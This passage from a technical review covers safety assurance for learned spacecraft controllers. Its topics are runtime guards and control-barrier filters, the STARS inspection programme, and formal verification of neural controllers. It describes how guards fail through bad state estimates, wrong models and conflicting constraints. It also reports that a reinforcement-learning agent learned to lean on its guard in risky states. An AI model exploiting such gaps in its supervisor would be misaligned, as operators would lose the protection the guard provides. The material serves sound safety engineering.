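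All of these results come from mathematical models and simulation, so each certificate is only as reliable as its model. The original docking and pursuit models simplified how a thruster moves the spacecraft within each one-second step. When Jain and colleagues used a more accurate version, every design they rechecked kept a certificate. But the six tightest guarantees in the pursuit problem, where a spacecraft chases a manoeuvring target, became 2.9 to 4.7 times looser, and the designs that had ranked best no longer did.

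### Language-model agents above validated solvers

GURU, built by Grosvenor and colleagues at the company MSBAI, keeps language models furthest from the final decision. An operator types a request, and a language model translates it into records with explicit values, units and limits. Smaller learned models propose settings, a rules engine checks them, and a validated physics program runs the calculation that determines the decision. The company believes language models should not automate consequential safety decisions.

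Its main test was on simulations of airflow around aircraft, which fail if the software divides the surrounding space into a poor grid. The company ran 100 cases, with one attempt each, on aircraft shapes that were new to the system. The simulation ran to the end in 92 cases and converged on a stable answer in 74. An earlier version had converged in 0.75 per cent of cases.

That comparison overstates the AI's contribution, because a new grid generator with random settings had already raised the rate to 39 per cent. The learned settings accounted for the rest of the increase. Convergence also doesn't prove that the answer matches a real aircraft.

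The company also measured what the symbolic part contributes. In an earlier test on 312 aircraft surfaces, the full system produced a fine enough grid next to 98 per cent of the surface. Without the symbolic constraints, the figure fell to 85 per cent. Removing either of two learned parts reduced it more, by 23 and 18 points. The test measured grid quality, so it can't show how well a rules engine would stop dangerous commands. The application closest to controlling hazardous hardware is a nuclear reactor, where the gate that would reject such commands is still a research target.

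If a learned model discards an option, the solver at the end of the chain can't check it. In aircraft design this may only mean losing a good idea, but a search for satellites about to collide could miss a warning. GURU uses geometric tests to discard pairs of objects that can never meet, which is safer than using a learned model for that step. Its best learned risk score for close approaches had an F1 of 0.628 on recorded data, which is far too low to rely on when deciding which pairs to ignore.

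### Readable parts and later explanations

A component is readable by construction if engineers can inspect the same thing that runs. The docking formula qualifies because its eight numbers are the whole controller. Jain and colleagues could see from those numbers that Astra's designs nearly cancelled a sideways coupling caused by orbital motion, and they calculated that this saved at most about one step. When a sideways thruster had half its normal strength, only one of 20 designs kept its certificate, and they could trace this to the numbers, which were based on equally strong thrusters. They caution, however, that an explicit formula doesn't automatically make a complex system easy to understand.

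An explanation produced afterwards is a second calculation about a component that remains opaque. One common method, SHAP, splits a prediction into a contribution from each input:

prediction = baseline + φ(1) + φ(2) + … + φ(k)

Here φ(i) is the amount credited to input i. Grosvenor and colleagues used SHAP on a model that predicts whether an airflow simulation will converge. In one case, the model gave a 90 per cent chance of success, which SHAP attributed to a favourable speed, aircraft size and solver setting. The simulation failed when the solver was run. SHAP had shown which inputs raised the predicted chance, but it couldn't identify the missing information that made the prediction wrong.

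A language model's written reasoning has a similar weakness. The same process generates the reasoning and the answer, so the reasoning may not show how the model reached its answer.

There is little direct evidence that explanations help engineers find faults. Grosvenor and colleagues analysed about 15,000 airflow runs with SHAP and other methods, and used the results to choose better settings for later runs. However, there was no comparison group working without the explanations, and the company also changed the grid generator, so it is unclear how much the explanations contributed to any improvement. A better test would be to plant known faults in a network and compare how many of them engineers find with and without explanations. Until a team has such a result for its own tools, it should use explanations to decide what to test next, not as evidence that the component is safe.

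The evidence for inspecting explicit parts is also limited, but more concrete. Jain and colleagues had AI agents attack their own checking software. The agents found a rounding error that could understate a docking time by one step, and found that an audit of the proof logs would accept a proof of a false statement. Both faults were in code and records that a reviewer could read, and the researchers could reproduce and fix them.

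### Wrong rules and false inputs

A rule can be easy to read and still be wrong. The docking guard's original retreat rule, for example, would have been dangerous just after the latch closed. Checking that the software implements the rule correctly would not reveal this error. Similarly, a proof can establish that a formula meets a stated requirement, but people still have to judge whether the requirement is right.

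A symbolic checker can also fail because of errors in the perception that feeds it. Suppose a rule forbids any approach that passes within 20 centimetres of a solar panel. The true clearance is 10 centimetres, but the network places the panel 30 centimetres too far away. The checker receives a clearance of 40 centimetres, applies the rule correctly and permits the forbidden approach. An "unknown" output prevents this only if the software detects that the network is unreliable, and a network can give wrong answers with high confidence on unfamiliar images. Wang and colleagues note the same problem in robots that plan in steps. If a faulty detector reports that a grasp has succeeded, the planner moves on as if the robot were holding the object.

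Measurement errors can also invalidate proofs. When Jain and colleagues added these errors to their docking designs, the certificates held only for errors below 0.5 to 1 millimetre, depending on the design. The docking network in the earlier example could be off by 2 centimetres, at least 20 times the limit. If a team connected that network to one of these verified controllers, the proof would rest on a false assumption about the size of measurement errors.

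An explicit boundary is still useful despite these failures, because it lets the team see that one side needs millimetre accuracy and the other provides only centimetre accuracy. The team can then improve the sensor, relax the guarantee or add an independent measurement. A single network that turns images into thrust would give the team no such figures to compare.

### Comparing the five designs

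| Design | Consequence of a learned error | Onboard computing power | Physical model needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned perception, rule-based decisions | Correct rules act on a false scene | Moderate to high, mainly for images | Modest for the rules, better for tracking motion |
| Learned proposal, solver | Usually lost time, if the solver's inputs are right | Enough to run the solver before a deadline | Good model of the vehicle and obstacles |
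| Learned planner, symbolic supervisor | A harmful plan runs if no rule forbids it | Low for the rules, variable for the planner | Can be rough if the rules have wide margins |
| AI at design time only | Wasted design work, if the checker is sound | Very low | Accurate, yet simple enough for a proof |
| Language-model agents, validated solvers | Wasted computing, or an option or warning lost before the solver runs | Very high, so usually on the ground | A validated solver for each decision |

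The team should first narrow the choice of design by considering what an error could cause. If a wrong output could cause a collision, the team needs a conventional component that can prevent it without relying on the same faulty information. For example, a solver that gets its obstacle positions from the camera network does not protect against errors in that network. If a wrong output would only waste an observation, learned perception with simple rules may be enough.

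Limits on computing power and memory then rule out some designs. The docking formula needs eight multiplications per step. Astrobee's network needs about 287,000 for each trajectory, plus the solver's work. One language model that GURU used to operate graphics software has 27 billion weights. Even at one byte per weight, it would need about 100 times the memory of the Perseverance rover's main computer.

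A solver or proof is only as reliable as the physical model it uses. Engineers understand the motion of a free-flying spacecraft well, so both methods suit it. Soil is harder to model. Wang and colleagues cite tests on aircraft flights that simulate reduced gravity, in which wheels gripped less and sank further than in ground tests with the same load. A rover team is therefore better off with rules that stop the vehicle early, based on measured wheel slip, than with a precise proof that relies on an inaccurate soil model. The physical model can also change during a mission. Once the servicer captures the satellite, the joined vehicle has a different mass and balance from the servicer alone, so a certificate for the approach no longer applies.

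## Guarding the AI's commands while it runs

Proofs and tests done before launch hold only for the conditions engineers assumed. During flight, a guard checks the AI's commands and replaces dangerous ones. The docking aid's guard had one response, which was to retreat when two sensors disagreed. An AI that fires thrusters needs a more capable guard, because a command that looks harmless can leave the spacecraft moving too fast to stop. The guard has to determine whether the spacecraft could still reach safety after the command takes effect.

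### The Simplex architecture

Engineers often build this protection on a pattern called the Simplex architecture. It combines a high-performance controller that is not fully verified, a simpler verified fallback controller, and a switch that selects which one drives the actuators. The high-performance controller flies the spacecraft until the spacecraft nears the edge of its safe set, when the switch hands control to the fallback. Grosvenor and colleagues trace the pattern to a 2001 paper by Sha and cite later uses in aircraft flight control and spacecraft autonomy.

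With this pattern, the team can prove that the spacecraft is safe without showing that the neural network gives a good command in every situation. The team has to show that the fallback keeps the spacecraft safe from every state in the safe set, and that the switch acts before the spacecraft leaves that set. If both are true, even a network that outputs random thrusts can't cause a collision, though it won't complete the mission.

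*Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of recommendations for civil aviation published by NASA, divides the guard into four functions. Input assurance checks that the guard receives valid data from the right sources. The monitor detects a coming violation, the switch disconnects the AI, and the backup takes over. The paper recommends that engineers verify that the backup is safe when it starts from any state in which the monitor might trigger it, and that the guard meet at least the same level of assurance as the function it monitors.

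It is less clear how much assurance of the AI a guard can replace. The standards body ASTM's practice F3269 for aircraft allows runtime assurance either instead of design-time assurance or alongside it. Brat and Pai hold that a guard never removes the duty to assure the AI. The docking example supports their stricter view, because the project could meet its safety limit only if both the guard and the network were reliable enough.

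Hobbs (2023) considers neural network controllers difficult or impossible to certify under MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's airworthiness criteria. A guard could make certification possible, but the committee behind the criteria did not foresee the newer kinds of guard that adjust commands, so a team using one has to work out for itself how to comply.

### Choosing how the guard checks and responds

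A guard can check the spacecraft's present state or a predicted trajectory. To check the present state, it puts the position and speed into a formula. This is fast and easy to test, but someone has to find a formula that correctly describes which states are safe. To check a trajectory, it simulates the fallback from the state the spacecraft is about to enter. The guard accepts the command if the simulated spacecraft stays within every limit and finishes in a state that engineers already know to be safe, such as a stable parking orbit. Without that last condition, the guard could accept a command after a 20-second simulation even though the spacecraft would collide with something in the 21st second.

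The guard can then respond by switching or by filtering. A switch replaces the AI's command. It is simple to verify, but it acts abruptly and usually enforces only one or a few limits. A filter changes the command only as much as the limits require and can enforce many limits at once, but the flight computer usually has to solve a small optimisation problem in every control cycle. Gomez, Belfo and colleagues (2026) apply filtering to launch vehicles in *Safety Filter for Rocket Thrust Vector Control*, partly because engineers can add a filter to existing control software without redesigning it.

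In their framework for testing spacecraft autonomy, Hobbs and colleagues distinguish guards by what their fallback does. A recovery guard only avoids harm, so on the refuelling servicer it would make the craft back away from the satellite. A reversionary guard can also finish the job, in this case by handing over to a conventional controller that docks more slowly. A watchdog such as BetterNet, which predicts when a network's performance will drop, could trigger that handover before the servicer comes near any limit.

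These options also depend on which commands the guard can access. Suppose the AI outputs a direction for the camera, and a sealed unit from another supplier turns that direction into torques. The guard can replace the direction or change the target that the AI receives (a method called a command reference governor), but it cannot adjust the torques. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guards at this higher level intervene more often than necessary and cannot directly enforce limits on torque or velocity. A team that wants a filter should therefore make sure it can access the low-level commands before it buys the control unit.

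### Deriving a filter

A filter needs a function h(x) of the spacecraft's state x that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. For an approach, h can be the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. The spacecraft is safe as long as h never falls below zero, so the filter limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

The engineer chooses the positive number γ. Deep inside the safe set, h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge, h is zero and may not fall at all. If h falls as fast as the rule permits, then

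h(t) = h(0) × e^(−γt)

which shrinks towards zero without ever crossing it. When the actuators can satisfy the rule from every state in the safe set, engineers call h a control barrier function.

In each control cycle, the filter looks for the command u that is closest to the AI's command:

minimise |u − u(AI)|², subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh and the actuator limits

If the AI's command already satisfies the rule, the filter passes it on unchanged. Each further safety limit adds another h and another constraint to the problem. On most spacecraft, acceleration is proportional to thrust, so each constraint is linear in u and standard solvers handle the problem quickly.

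### An approach in one dimension

Suppose the servicer flies straight towards a holding point near the satellite, where it must be able to stop. It is d metres away and closing at speed v, and u is its closing acceleration, so a positive u makes it approach faster. Its thrusters can brake at no more than a = 0.02 m/s². Stopping takes v²/(2a) metres, so the distance to spare is

h = d − v²/(2a)

At 100 metres and 1.5 m/s, the servicer needs 56.25 metres to stop, and h is 43.75 metres.

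The distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate u, which gives

dh/dt = −v − (v/a) × u

Putting this into the rule and solving for u gives the largest closing acceleration the filter permits:

u ≤ a × (γh/v − 1)

With γ = 0.05 per second, the limit is about +0.009 m/s², so the servicer may still speed up a little. With γ = 0.02, the limit is about −0.008 m/s², and the servicer must already brake at roughly 40 per cent of full power. If the AI commands +0.015, the filter lowers it to +0.009 in the first case and to −0.008 in the second. The filter does not change a command of −0.010, which brakes harder than either limit requires.

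Inside the safe set, where h is zero or more, the limit given by the formula never drops below −a, which is full braking, so the thrusters can always stay within the limit.

A larger γ leaves the AI in control for longer, but the filter then intervenes later and harder, with less room for error. A smaller γ gives a gentler, slower approach. The spare distance can halve in 14 seconds if γ is 0.05, and in 35 seconds if it is 0.02. At a steady 1.5 m/s, braking must begin 86 metres out if γ is 0.05, and 131 metres out if it is 0.02. A plain switch could wait until 56 metres and then brake at full power.

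So far the example assumes that braking starts at once. If sensing, computing and firing the thrusters take 5 seconds, the servicer covers another 5v metres first:

h = d − 5v − v²/(2a)

Setting h to zero gives the greatest safe speed. At 100 metres from the holding point, the 5-second delay lowers this speed from 2.0 to about 1.9 m/s, or to 1.8 m/s if the AI is accelerating at 0.02 m/s² throughout the delay. The delay matters much more, proportionally, at close range. At 1 metre, it lowers the greatest safe speed from 0.20 to 0.12 m/s.

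### Filters and learned controllers in the STARS programme

The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) combined filters of this kind with learned controllers in a three-year programme called STARS. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes the work. In the programme's hypothetical mission, one or more small satellites, called deputies, inspect another satellite, called the chief. A point on the chief counts as inspected once a deputy has seen it in sunlight.

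The team trained the controllers by reinforcement learning. They began with one deputy that controlled only its position, then added rotation, and later varied the number of deputies. For three inspectors and 20 fixed inspection points, they split the task between two learned layers, one that chose each satellite's next waypoint and one that flew the satellite there. But training alone did not make the group safe, because the satellites had trouble learning to avoid each other. If waypoints were less than 250 metres apart and the paths were likely to cross, a collision was almost certain.

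The STARS guard covers many more limits than the one-dimensional example. The deputies must keep apart, slow down as they near the chief, and keep sensitive instruments pointed away from the Sun. They must also stay charged, stay within their temperature range, and remain able to reach a ground station. The paper gives a total of 14 constraints but lists 11, perhaps because limits such as velocity apply separately along each axis. A filter enforces the constraints that fit barrier functions, and a switch handles the rest, such as the limit on total fuel use.

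A guard can also distort what the AI learns. The team found that if a guard was active during training and the AI was not penalized for the guard's interventions, the AI learned to rely on the guard in risky states instead of acting safely itself. The team suggests subtracting points from the reward for each intervention. A project should also test the AI in simulation with the guard disconnected, to see how often the guard is all that prevents an accident.

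The team tested the combination on drones that moved as satellites would in orbit. The paper reports, only in general terms, that the controller kept inspecting and stayed within its safety limits despite disturbances. In a test at the Georgia Institute of Technology, people used a joystick to turn a floating platform, and the guard kept the platform's sensor out of a forbidden cone.

### Whether the filter runs fast enough

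A filter is useful only if it finishes before the next command is due. In *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) timed the STARS inspection software on one radiation-tolerant board and three commercial ones. They used a collision limit with the same stopping-distance form as the servicer's. They estimated that the mission needs no more than ten commands a second, which allows 100 milliseconds for each.

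| Component tested alone | Typical time, radiation-tolerant board | Longest time, radiation-tolerant board | Longest time, commercial boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.025 ms | 0.16 ms | 5.3 ms |
| Filter using a formula | 0.12 ms | 0.42 ms | 148 ms |
| Filter using a predicted trajectory, in 1-second steps | 5.5 ms | 9.2 ms | 64 ms |
| Filter using the state one time step ahead | 4 to 15 ms | 60,000 ms | 579 ms |

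The bottom row describes a discrete-time filter, which suits guards that run less often. Its equations are often nonlinear, and the solver sometimes failed to find an answer within the researchers' 60-second cut-off, in which time a servicer closing at 1.5 m/s travels 90 metres.

Dunlap and colleagues conclude that every configuration except the discrete-time filter can run ten times a second. This is a little generous, because the longest times they cite come from states known to be safe. One run on a commercial board took 148 milliseconds, longer than the 100 milliseconds available at that rate. It came from a set that included possibly unsafe states, where a guard matters most. The STARS paper also says that most of the longest times were well below 2 milliseconds on both kinds of board, but the commercial boards' results don't support this.

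The boards are hard to compare because the commercial ones ran Python and the radiation-tolerant one ran C++. The tests included none of the slower radiation-hardened processors. The longest time measured in a test is also not a proven maximum, so a flight filter needs a deadline and a fallback command, as Astrobee's trajectory solver does.

### What STARS left untested about operators

In the STARS design, a person supervises the satellite and can override it. The prototype interface lets this operator choose among trained controllers, such as one that saves fuel or one that works faster. The operator can also change the guard's limits, rank them by priority or turn them off. A timeline shows when the guard intervened and why. The timeline matters because operators cannot see the satellite and depend on its telemetry, according to AFRL's programme fact sheet, *Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible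 Spacecraft (STARS)*.

The team connected the interface to the drone laboratory but left a study with experienced spacecraft operators to future work, so it is not known whether operators would understand an intervention, notice that a controller was outside its training, or trust the system to the right degree. The team also had not measured the risk that the controls themselves add. An operator who turns off a limit to finish an inspection removes a protection that the hazard analysis may depend on. A project adopting such an interface should include these controls in its hazard analysis and lock the limits that prevent collisions.

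### A guard that stopped a capable controller

A guard can also prevent the recovery it is meant to protect. *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, June 2026) studied this in a simulated spacecraft with a learned controller that inferred actuator faults from their effects and adapted to them. Within the range of faults used in training, the controller recovered from 97.8 per cent of faults that reversed an actuator's direction and 94.4 per cent of those that changed its strength. A conventional controller with no knowledge of the faults recovered from none. The best conventional adaptive controller recovered from 55 per cent of the changes in strength.

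The controller operated behind a guard with nine formal rules. In one version, the guard latched, so once it had put the spacecraft into a safe hold, the spacecraft stayed there. This could stop even a capable controller from completing a recovery, because a controller that identifies a fault from its effects needs time, and the guard may latch if the spacecraft behaves badly in the meantime.

Shojaei's remedy was to make the guard take the adaptation into account and give the controller a deadline for recovery. The deadline came from a statistical method called split conformal prediction. In its basic form, engineers record the recovery times in n test runs that they did not use for training and sort them from shortest to longest. They then take the time at position

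(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

where α is the accepted chance that a recovery takes longer. With 99 runs and α = 0.05, the deadline is the 95th shortest time. A new recovery under the same conditions then has at least a 95 per cent chance of finishing by the deadline. With this change, the controller stayed 94.5 per cent autonomous, and the guard still caught cases in which it failed to recover.

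The method depends on future faults resembling those in the test runs. For faults outside the original training range, the controller succeeded only 57 to 67 per cent of the time, even after retraining. The spacecraft must also be able to wait safely. A satellite tumbling slowly in open space may be able to wait for minutes, but the servicer at 100 metres reaches its last safe braking point in 29 seconds if it holds its speed, so a longer deadline would not help.

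### Evidence from aircraft

Fighter aircraft already carry a guard that can take over the controls. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain. When it predicts a crash, it warns the pilot. If the pilot doesn't respond, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Brat and Pai cite it as an example of runtime assurance in service. According to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), flying into the ground is the leading cause of death in F-16 accidents, and hard manoeuvres can leave a pilot unconscious or disoriented.

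This is good evidence that people will accept a switching guard that acts only when a crash is close. It supports learned controllers less directly, because the system supervises human pilots. The aircraft's safety problem is also easier than a spacecraft's. The ground is fixed and mapped, and pulling up is the right response almost everywhere. For a spacecraft near another satellite, the right escape maneuver depends on the orbit, the other satellite's motion and the direction the spacecraft's thrusters point.

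Singletary and colleagues tested a newer guard on the X-62A, a modified F-16, in September 2024. It blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn:

u = (1 − λ) × u(pilot) + λ × u(backup), with λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is the smallest safety margin along the predicted turn, and β sets how close to the limit the backup begins to affect the command. λ rises from almost zero far from the limit, where the pilot has full control, to 1 at the limit, where the backup has taken over. Blending avoids the sudden handover of a switch and doesn't require solving an optimisation problem, as a filter does. However, the blended command is not necessarily the safe command closest to the pilot's.

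Over five flights and 14 test points, pilots tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The guard kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot pushed towards both limits. In the g-force test, it limited the command to between 0.2 and 4 g, but the aircraft briefly exceeded the limits by a fraction of a g, which the guard's simplified aircraft model had not predicted. Singletary and colleagues still count all 14 tests as successes, which is fair if the operating limit is set a little inside the dangerous one.

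The tests show that a guard based on barrier functions can withstand persistent bad commands on a full-size aircraft. A human pilot gave the commands in every test, so the tests do not show how the guard would work with an AI in control. There is less direct evidence from orbit. A learned controller developed from STARS has since flown on a small satellite, but Hobbs and colleagues left the analysis of its guard's performance to a later publication.

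### How guards fail

A filter can work exactly as designed and still permit a collision if its **state estimate** is wrong. To allow for sensor error, engineers can calculate h from the worst values the sensors might be hiding. If the servicer's distance could be wrong by 5 metres and its speed by 0.1 m/s, the spare distance at 100 metres becomes

h = 95 − 1.6²/(2 × 0.02) = 31 metres

The allowance is almost 13 metres, mostly because of the speed error. It protects the servicer only if the error limits are right. The guard also needs its own source of information, such as the docking aid's laser. Brat and Pai recommend that the monitor keep working under the conditions that make the AI fail. An independent sensor also makes it harder for an attacker to feed false data to both the guard and the AI.

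A **wrong model** has similar effects. Suppose a thruster fault halves the servicer's maximum deceleration to 0.01 m/s². At 1.5 m/s, it now needs 112.5 metres to stop but has only 100. A guard that still assumes full braking calculates that there are 43.75 metres to spare, although the servicer is actually 12.5 metres short. Engineers can assume the weakest braking they consider credible, which lowers the highest speed the guard can allow at 100 metres from 2.0 to 1.4 m/s. They can also measure the thrusters' effect in flight and update the model. STARS researchers developed filters that tolerate unmodelled disturbances, but only up to a size the designer specifies.

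Limits that are each sensible can produce **conflicting constraints**. Suppose the filter requires the servicer to brake at 0.008 m/s² or harder to protect the satellite ahead. A second spacecraft is following closely, and to protect it, the servicer must brake no harder than 0.005. No command satisfies both limits, so the solver has no answer. If one of the limits were soft, meaning that breaking it is undesirable but tolerable, the filter could relax it by an amount s and pay a penalty:

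minimise |u − u(AI)|² + p × s²

A large p keeps the violation small. This works when avoiding a collision conflicts with pointing an antenna, but not when avoiding one collision conflicts with avoiding another, since neither collision is acceptable. In that case, the mission plan has to keep the spacecraft far enough apart that the conflict never arises. Checking each limit separately would not reveal such conflicts, so the team has to search for states in which no command satisfies all the hard limits together.

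Sometimes there is **no safe fallback**. A servicer moving at 2.2 m/s needs 121 metres to stop, so braking can't prevent a collision if it is only 100 metres away. A guard has to act before the spacecraft reaches such a state, and the mission must not give the AI control of a spacecraft that is already in one. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) tested a guard on a simulated Earth-observation satellite that chose between operating modes. In 20.4 per cent of the modelled states, no action could guarantee safety. All 1,000 guarded simulations still stayed safe for the full ten orbits, while every unguarded one failed, usually because the satellite ran out of power. Because the unguarded controller always failed, the test is better evidence that a guard can rescue a poor controller than that it can supervise a good one.

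Even a sound fallback may need hardware that has stopped working. If the servicer loses its thrusters at 1.5 m/s, it reaches the holding point 67 seconds later and keeps going, however much spare distance the guard had calculated. For this case, STARS requires that a deputy's natural motion miss the chief if thrust fails. Some closed elliptical paths around the chief meet that requirement without using fuel, so they are useful both as parking orbits and as a fallback.

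A guard that intervenes too often can ruin a mission even if it prevents every accident. Each unnecessary retreat uses fuel and time, and operators may respond by loosening the limits. Control can also flip back and forth between the guard and the AI if the guard returns it as soon as the spacecraft is just inside the boundary. Engineers prevent this by requiring a larger margin to return control than to take it. For example, the servicer's guard might take over when h falls to 5 metres and hand control back only when h exceeds 15 metres.

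To find out how often a guard intervenes unnecessarily, the team can save the simulated state at each intervention and rerun the simulation from there with the guard disconnected. If the AI stays within the limits, the intervention was unnecessary. The count depends on the simulator, and staying within the limits by a few centimetres shouldn't be taken as proof that the guard was wrong. Still, the reruns let the team compare values of γ by how many accidents each one prevents and how many missions it stops the AI from completing.

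## Verifying the learned component before flight

A guard limits the harm a network can do, but the docking project still allows the network only one dangerous error per 100 approaches. The team has to show before launch that the network stays within that limit. The team can examine the data used to develop the network, prove some of its properties mathematically, and test it and calculate what the results imply. Each kind of evidence depends on assumptions that the team has to check separately.

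### Checking the data

The team should inspect its training and test images as carefully as it would a written specification. The docking aid's operating domain covers distance, Sun angle and the target's turning rate. If the team divides these into five, six and four bands, it can count the images in each of the 120 combinations. If a combination has no images, the team must collect some or forbid those conditions in flight. Even a combination with many images may be poorly covered, because the images may all share something that nobody listed, such as a clean lens. The National Academies note that a safety case depends on the system operating in environments similar to those its designers considered.

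The test images also have to be independent of the training images. The camera takes ten images a second, so neighbouring images are almost identical. If the team shuffles all the images and sets aside every fifth one for testing, nearly every test image has a near-copy in the training set, and the network can score well by memorising. The team should instead set aside all the images from certain approaches. It should also keep a final test set unused until the design is frozen, because engineers who adjust a network after seeing its score gradually fit it to the test.

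Few photographs of a particular docking port in orbit exist before the mission, so most training images come from graphics software. These synthetic images are easy to produce and have exact labels, but they lack glare, blur and wrinkled insulation unless someone models them. To measure the effect of these differences, the team can photograph a mock-up under a strong lamp, render the same scenes and compare the network's errors on the two sets. If the typical error is 1 centimetre on the rendered images and 3 centimetres on the photographs, the network meets its 2-centimetre limit only on the rendered images. The photographs are the better evidence, although a lamp and a clean mock-up still differ from sunlight and a satellite that has spent years in orbit.

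### Pushing a set of states through the loop

A test checks one starting state. Reachability analysis checks every state in a set at once, by calculating where the whole set can go.

Suppose the probe is 8 to 12 centimetres off centre, and at each step the controller commands a correction of half the offset:

u = −0.5x, and the next offset is x + u

The true offset after one step is between 4 and 6 centimetres. A simple program that tracks only ranges calculates that x is between 8 and 12 and u is between −6 and −4. Adding the extremes gives a range of 2 to 8, which contains every true offset, so a safety proof based on it is valid. But after another step the program's range is −2 to 7, while the true range is 2 to 3. The calculated range keeps growing as the real uncertainty shrinks because the program does not track how u depends on x.

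Better tools keep track of this dependence by enclosing each node's curved response between two straight lines, which they can carry through the neural network from layer to layer. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, enclose the equations of motion in the same way, so the bounds pass through the network and the equations together. When the bounds are too loose, their program splits the set of states and analyses each piece separately.

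The tool then compares the calculated sets with the unsafe states. If they never overlap, no starting state leads to an unsafe one. If they do overlap, the danger may be real or may come from the overestimate. *POLAR-Express* (2023) therefore records four possible results: the property is proved, it is disproved, the calculation is too imprecise to tell, or the tool fails to finish.

Akinwande and colleagues compared six tools, including their own, on 12 standard problems. In one problem, a network with three hidden layers of 64 nodes controls the attitude of a rigid body. Three of the tools took 2.4 to 20 seconds to prove that the body avoids a forbidden set of states for 3 seconds.

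None of the six tools could prove that the spacecraft in the docking problem obeys its speed limit, which tightens as it approaches its target. The spacecraft starts 70 to 106 metres from the target along each of two axes. Four tools gave no conclusive result, and the other two did not support this kind of network. The starting conditions probably made the proof harder, because in the worst case the spacecraft starts at 0.396 m/s where the limit is 0.403 m/s. A tool that overestimates this speed by 2 per cent cannot prove that the spacecraft is safe.

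These calculations checked the state only once per control step, so they could miss a violation between steps. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) addresses this in a docking problem that starts 130 metres out. It divides the time between commands into short segments and encloses all the motion within each one.

Engineers can also run the analysis backwards, starting from the unsafe states and finding every state from which the network would lead to them. They would then know in which states to keep the AI from taking control. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) combine both directions in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, but note that backward analysis has received far less attention, partly because known techniques scale poorly.

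### Checking a neural certificate

With a certificate, engineers don't have to follow the spacecraft step by step. The docking formula described earlier had a certificate that a checker could confirm directly. A neural certificate does the same job for a learned controller, but the certificate V is itself a neural network. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, require three things of it:

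V(x) ≤ β for every starting state

V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state, where α is greater than β

V(x(t)) − V(x(t+1)) ≥ ε whenever V(x(t)) ≤ β and the spacecraft has not yet docked

The spacecraft starts with V at or below β, and V falls at every step, so the spacecraft cannot reach an unsafe state. V also has a lowest possible value, so it cannot fall forever, and the spacecraft must eventually dock. V is a Lyapunov function because its value falls, and the barrier between β and α is similar to the one a guard's filter uses.

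A program called Marabou checks a condition by searching for a state that violates it. It either finds one or proves that none exists. If it finds one, the researchers add nearby states to the training data, retrain the controller and the certificate together, and check again.

Mandal and colleagues used the same spacecraft, equations and speed limit as in the docking problem above, but with closer starting positions and much smaller networks. The controller had two hidden layers of 20 nodes each, and the certificate had two of 30. Within a 12-hour limit, the standard method succeeded only once, for the smallest starting region. When the researchers fixed V's values in the goal and unsafe regions by hand, they could prove docking from up to 3 metres away along each axis. They then chained five certificates, so that each controller brings the spacecraft into the region the next one covers.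 This extended the proof to 11 metres.

| Problem | Numbers in the state | Time covered | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude control, reachability | 6 | 3 seconds | 2.4 to 20 seconds | Proved by three of six tools |
| Docking from 70 to 106 m along each axis, reachability | 4 | 40 seconds | – | Proved by none of six tools |
| Docking from within 11 m along each axis, certificates | 4 | Until docking | About 5.7 hours, including training | Proved |

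The certificate guarantees docking but sets almost no limit on how long docking takes. The researchers set ε to one ten-millionth, so V could take up to ten million steps to fall by 1. In simulation, most of their ordinary trained controllers docked in about 50 to 60 steps. A team that needs a limit on time or fuel has to prove it separately.

The method also changes the controller during the search for a proof, so it may not help a team that wants to keep a controller it has already trained. Such a controller may not meet its safety requirements anyway. One network with two layers of 32 nodes docked in all of its 4,000 simulated runs but obeyed the speed limit in only 5 per cent of them.

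*Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) takes another approach to the same docking problem. The spacecraft often spirals in, so its distance from the target does not fall at every step. The researchers therefore used k-induction to try to prove that, from any state in a region, the spacecraft starts moving closer within some number of steps, k. Such a proof does not guarantee docking, because the spacecraft could keep getting closer by ever smaller amounts and never arrive.

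### Why proofs do not cover a whole mission

The docking problems above describe motion in a plane with four numbers, two for position and two for speed, and the spacecraft never turns. Describing full motion takes at least 12 numbers. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) explains why the extra numbers make verification harder. A checker that samples 100 values of each number needs 100 million points for four numbers and 10²⁴ for twelve. More sophisticated tools avoid checking every point, but none of the six in Akinwande and colleagues' comparison could verify a drone whose state had 12 numbers. Henzinger and colleagues propose checking the certificate during flight, and only for the states the spacecraft could reach next. That reduces the work, but engineers may not discover an invalid certificate until after launch.

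Larger networks are also harder to verify. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* that engineers can either model every node, which quickly requires too much computation, or summarise the whole network by the most its output can change for a given change in input. The summary takes little computation, but it can be so pessimistic that the proof fails. Their compromise uses conditions whose size depends only on the last two layers. It applies to vehicles whose motion is close to linear, and it bounds how far disturbances can push them off course but does not show that they avoid a particular obstacle.

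Systems that rely on camera images are even harder to verify, because no equation describes every picture a camera might take. Akinwande and colleagues studied a car that uses a neural network to brake for an obstacle, and they used a second network to generate the camera images. The state consisted of only two numbers, distance and speed, which they divided into 10,000 cells. Earlier work had left 3,868 cells neither proved safe nor shown to be unsafe. Their method resolved 1,116 of these, leaving more than a quarter of the grid unresolved. The proofs cover only images that the second network can generate.

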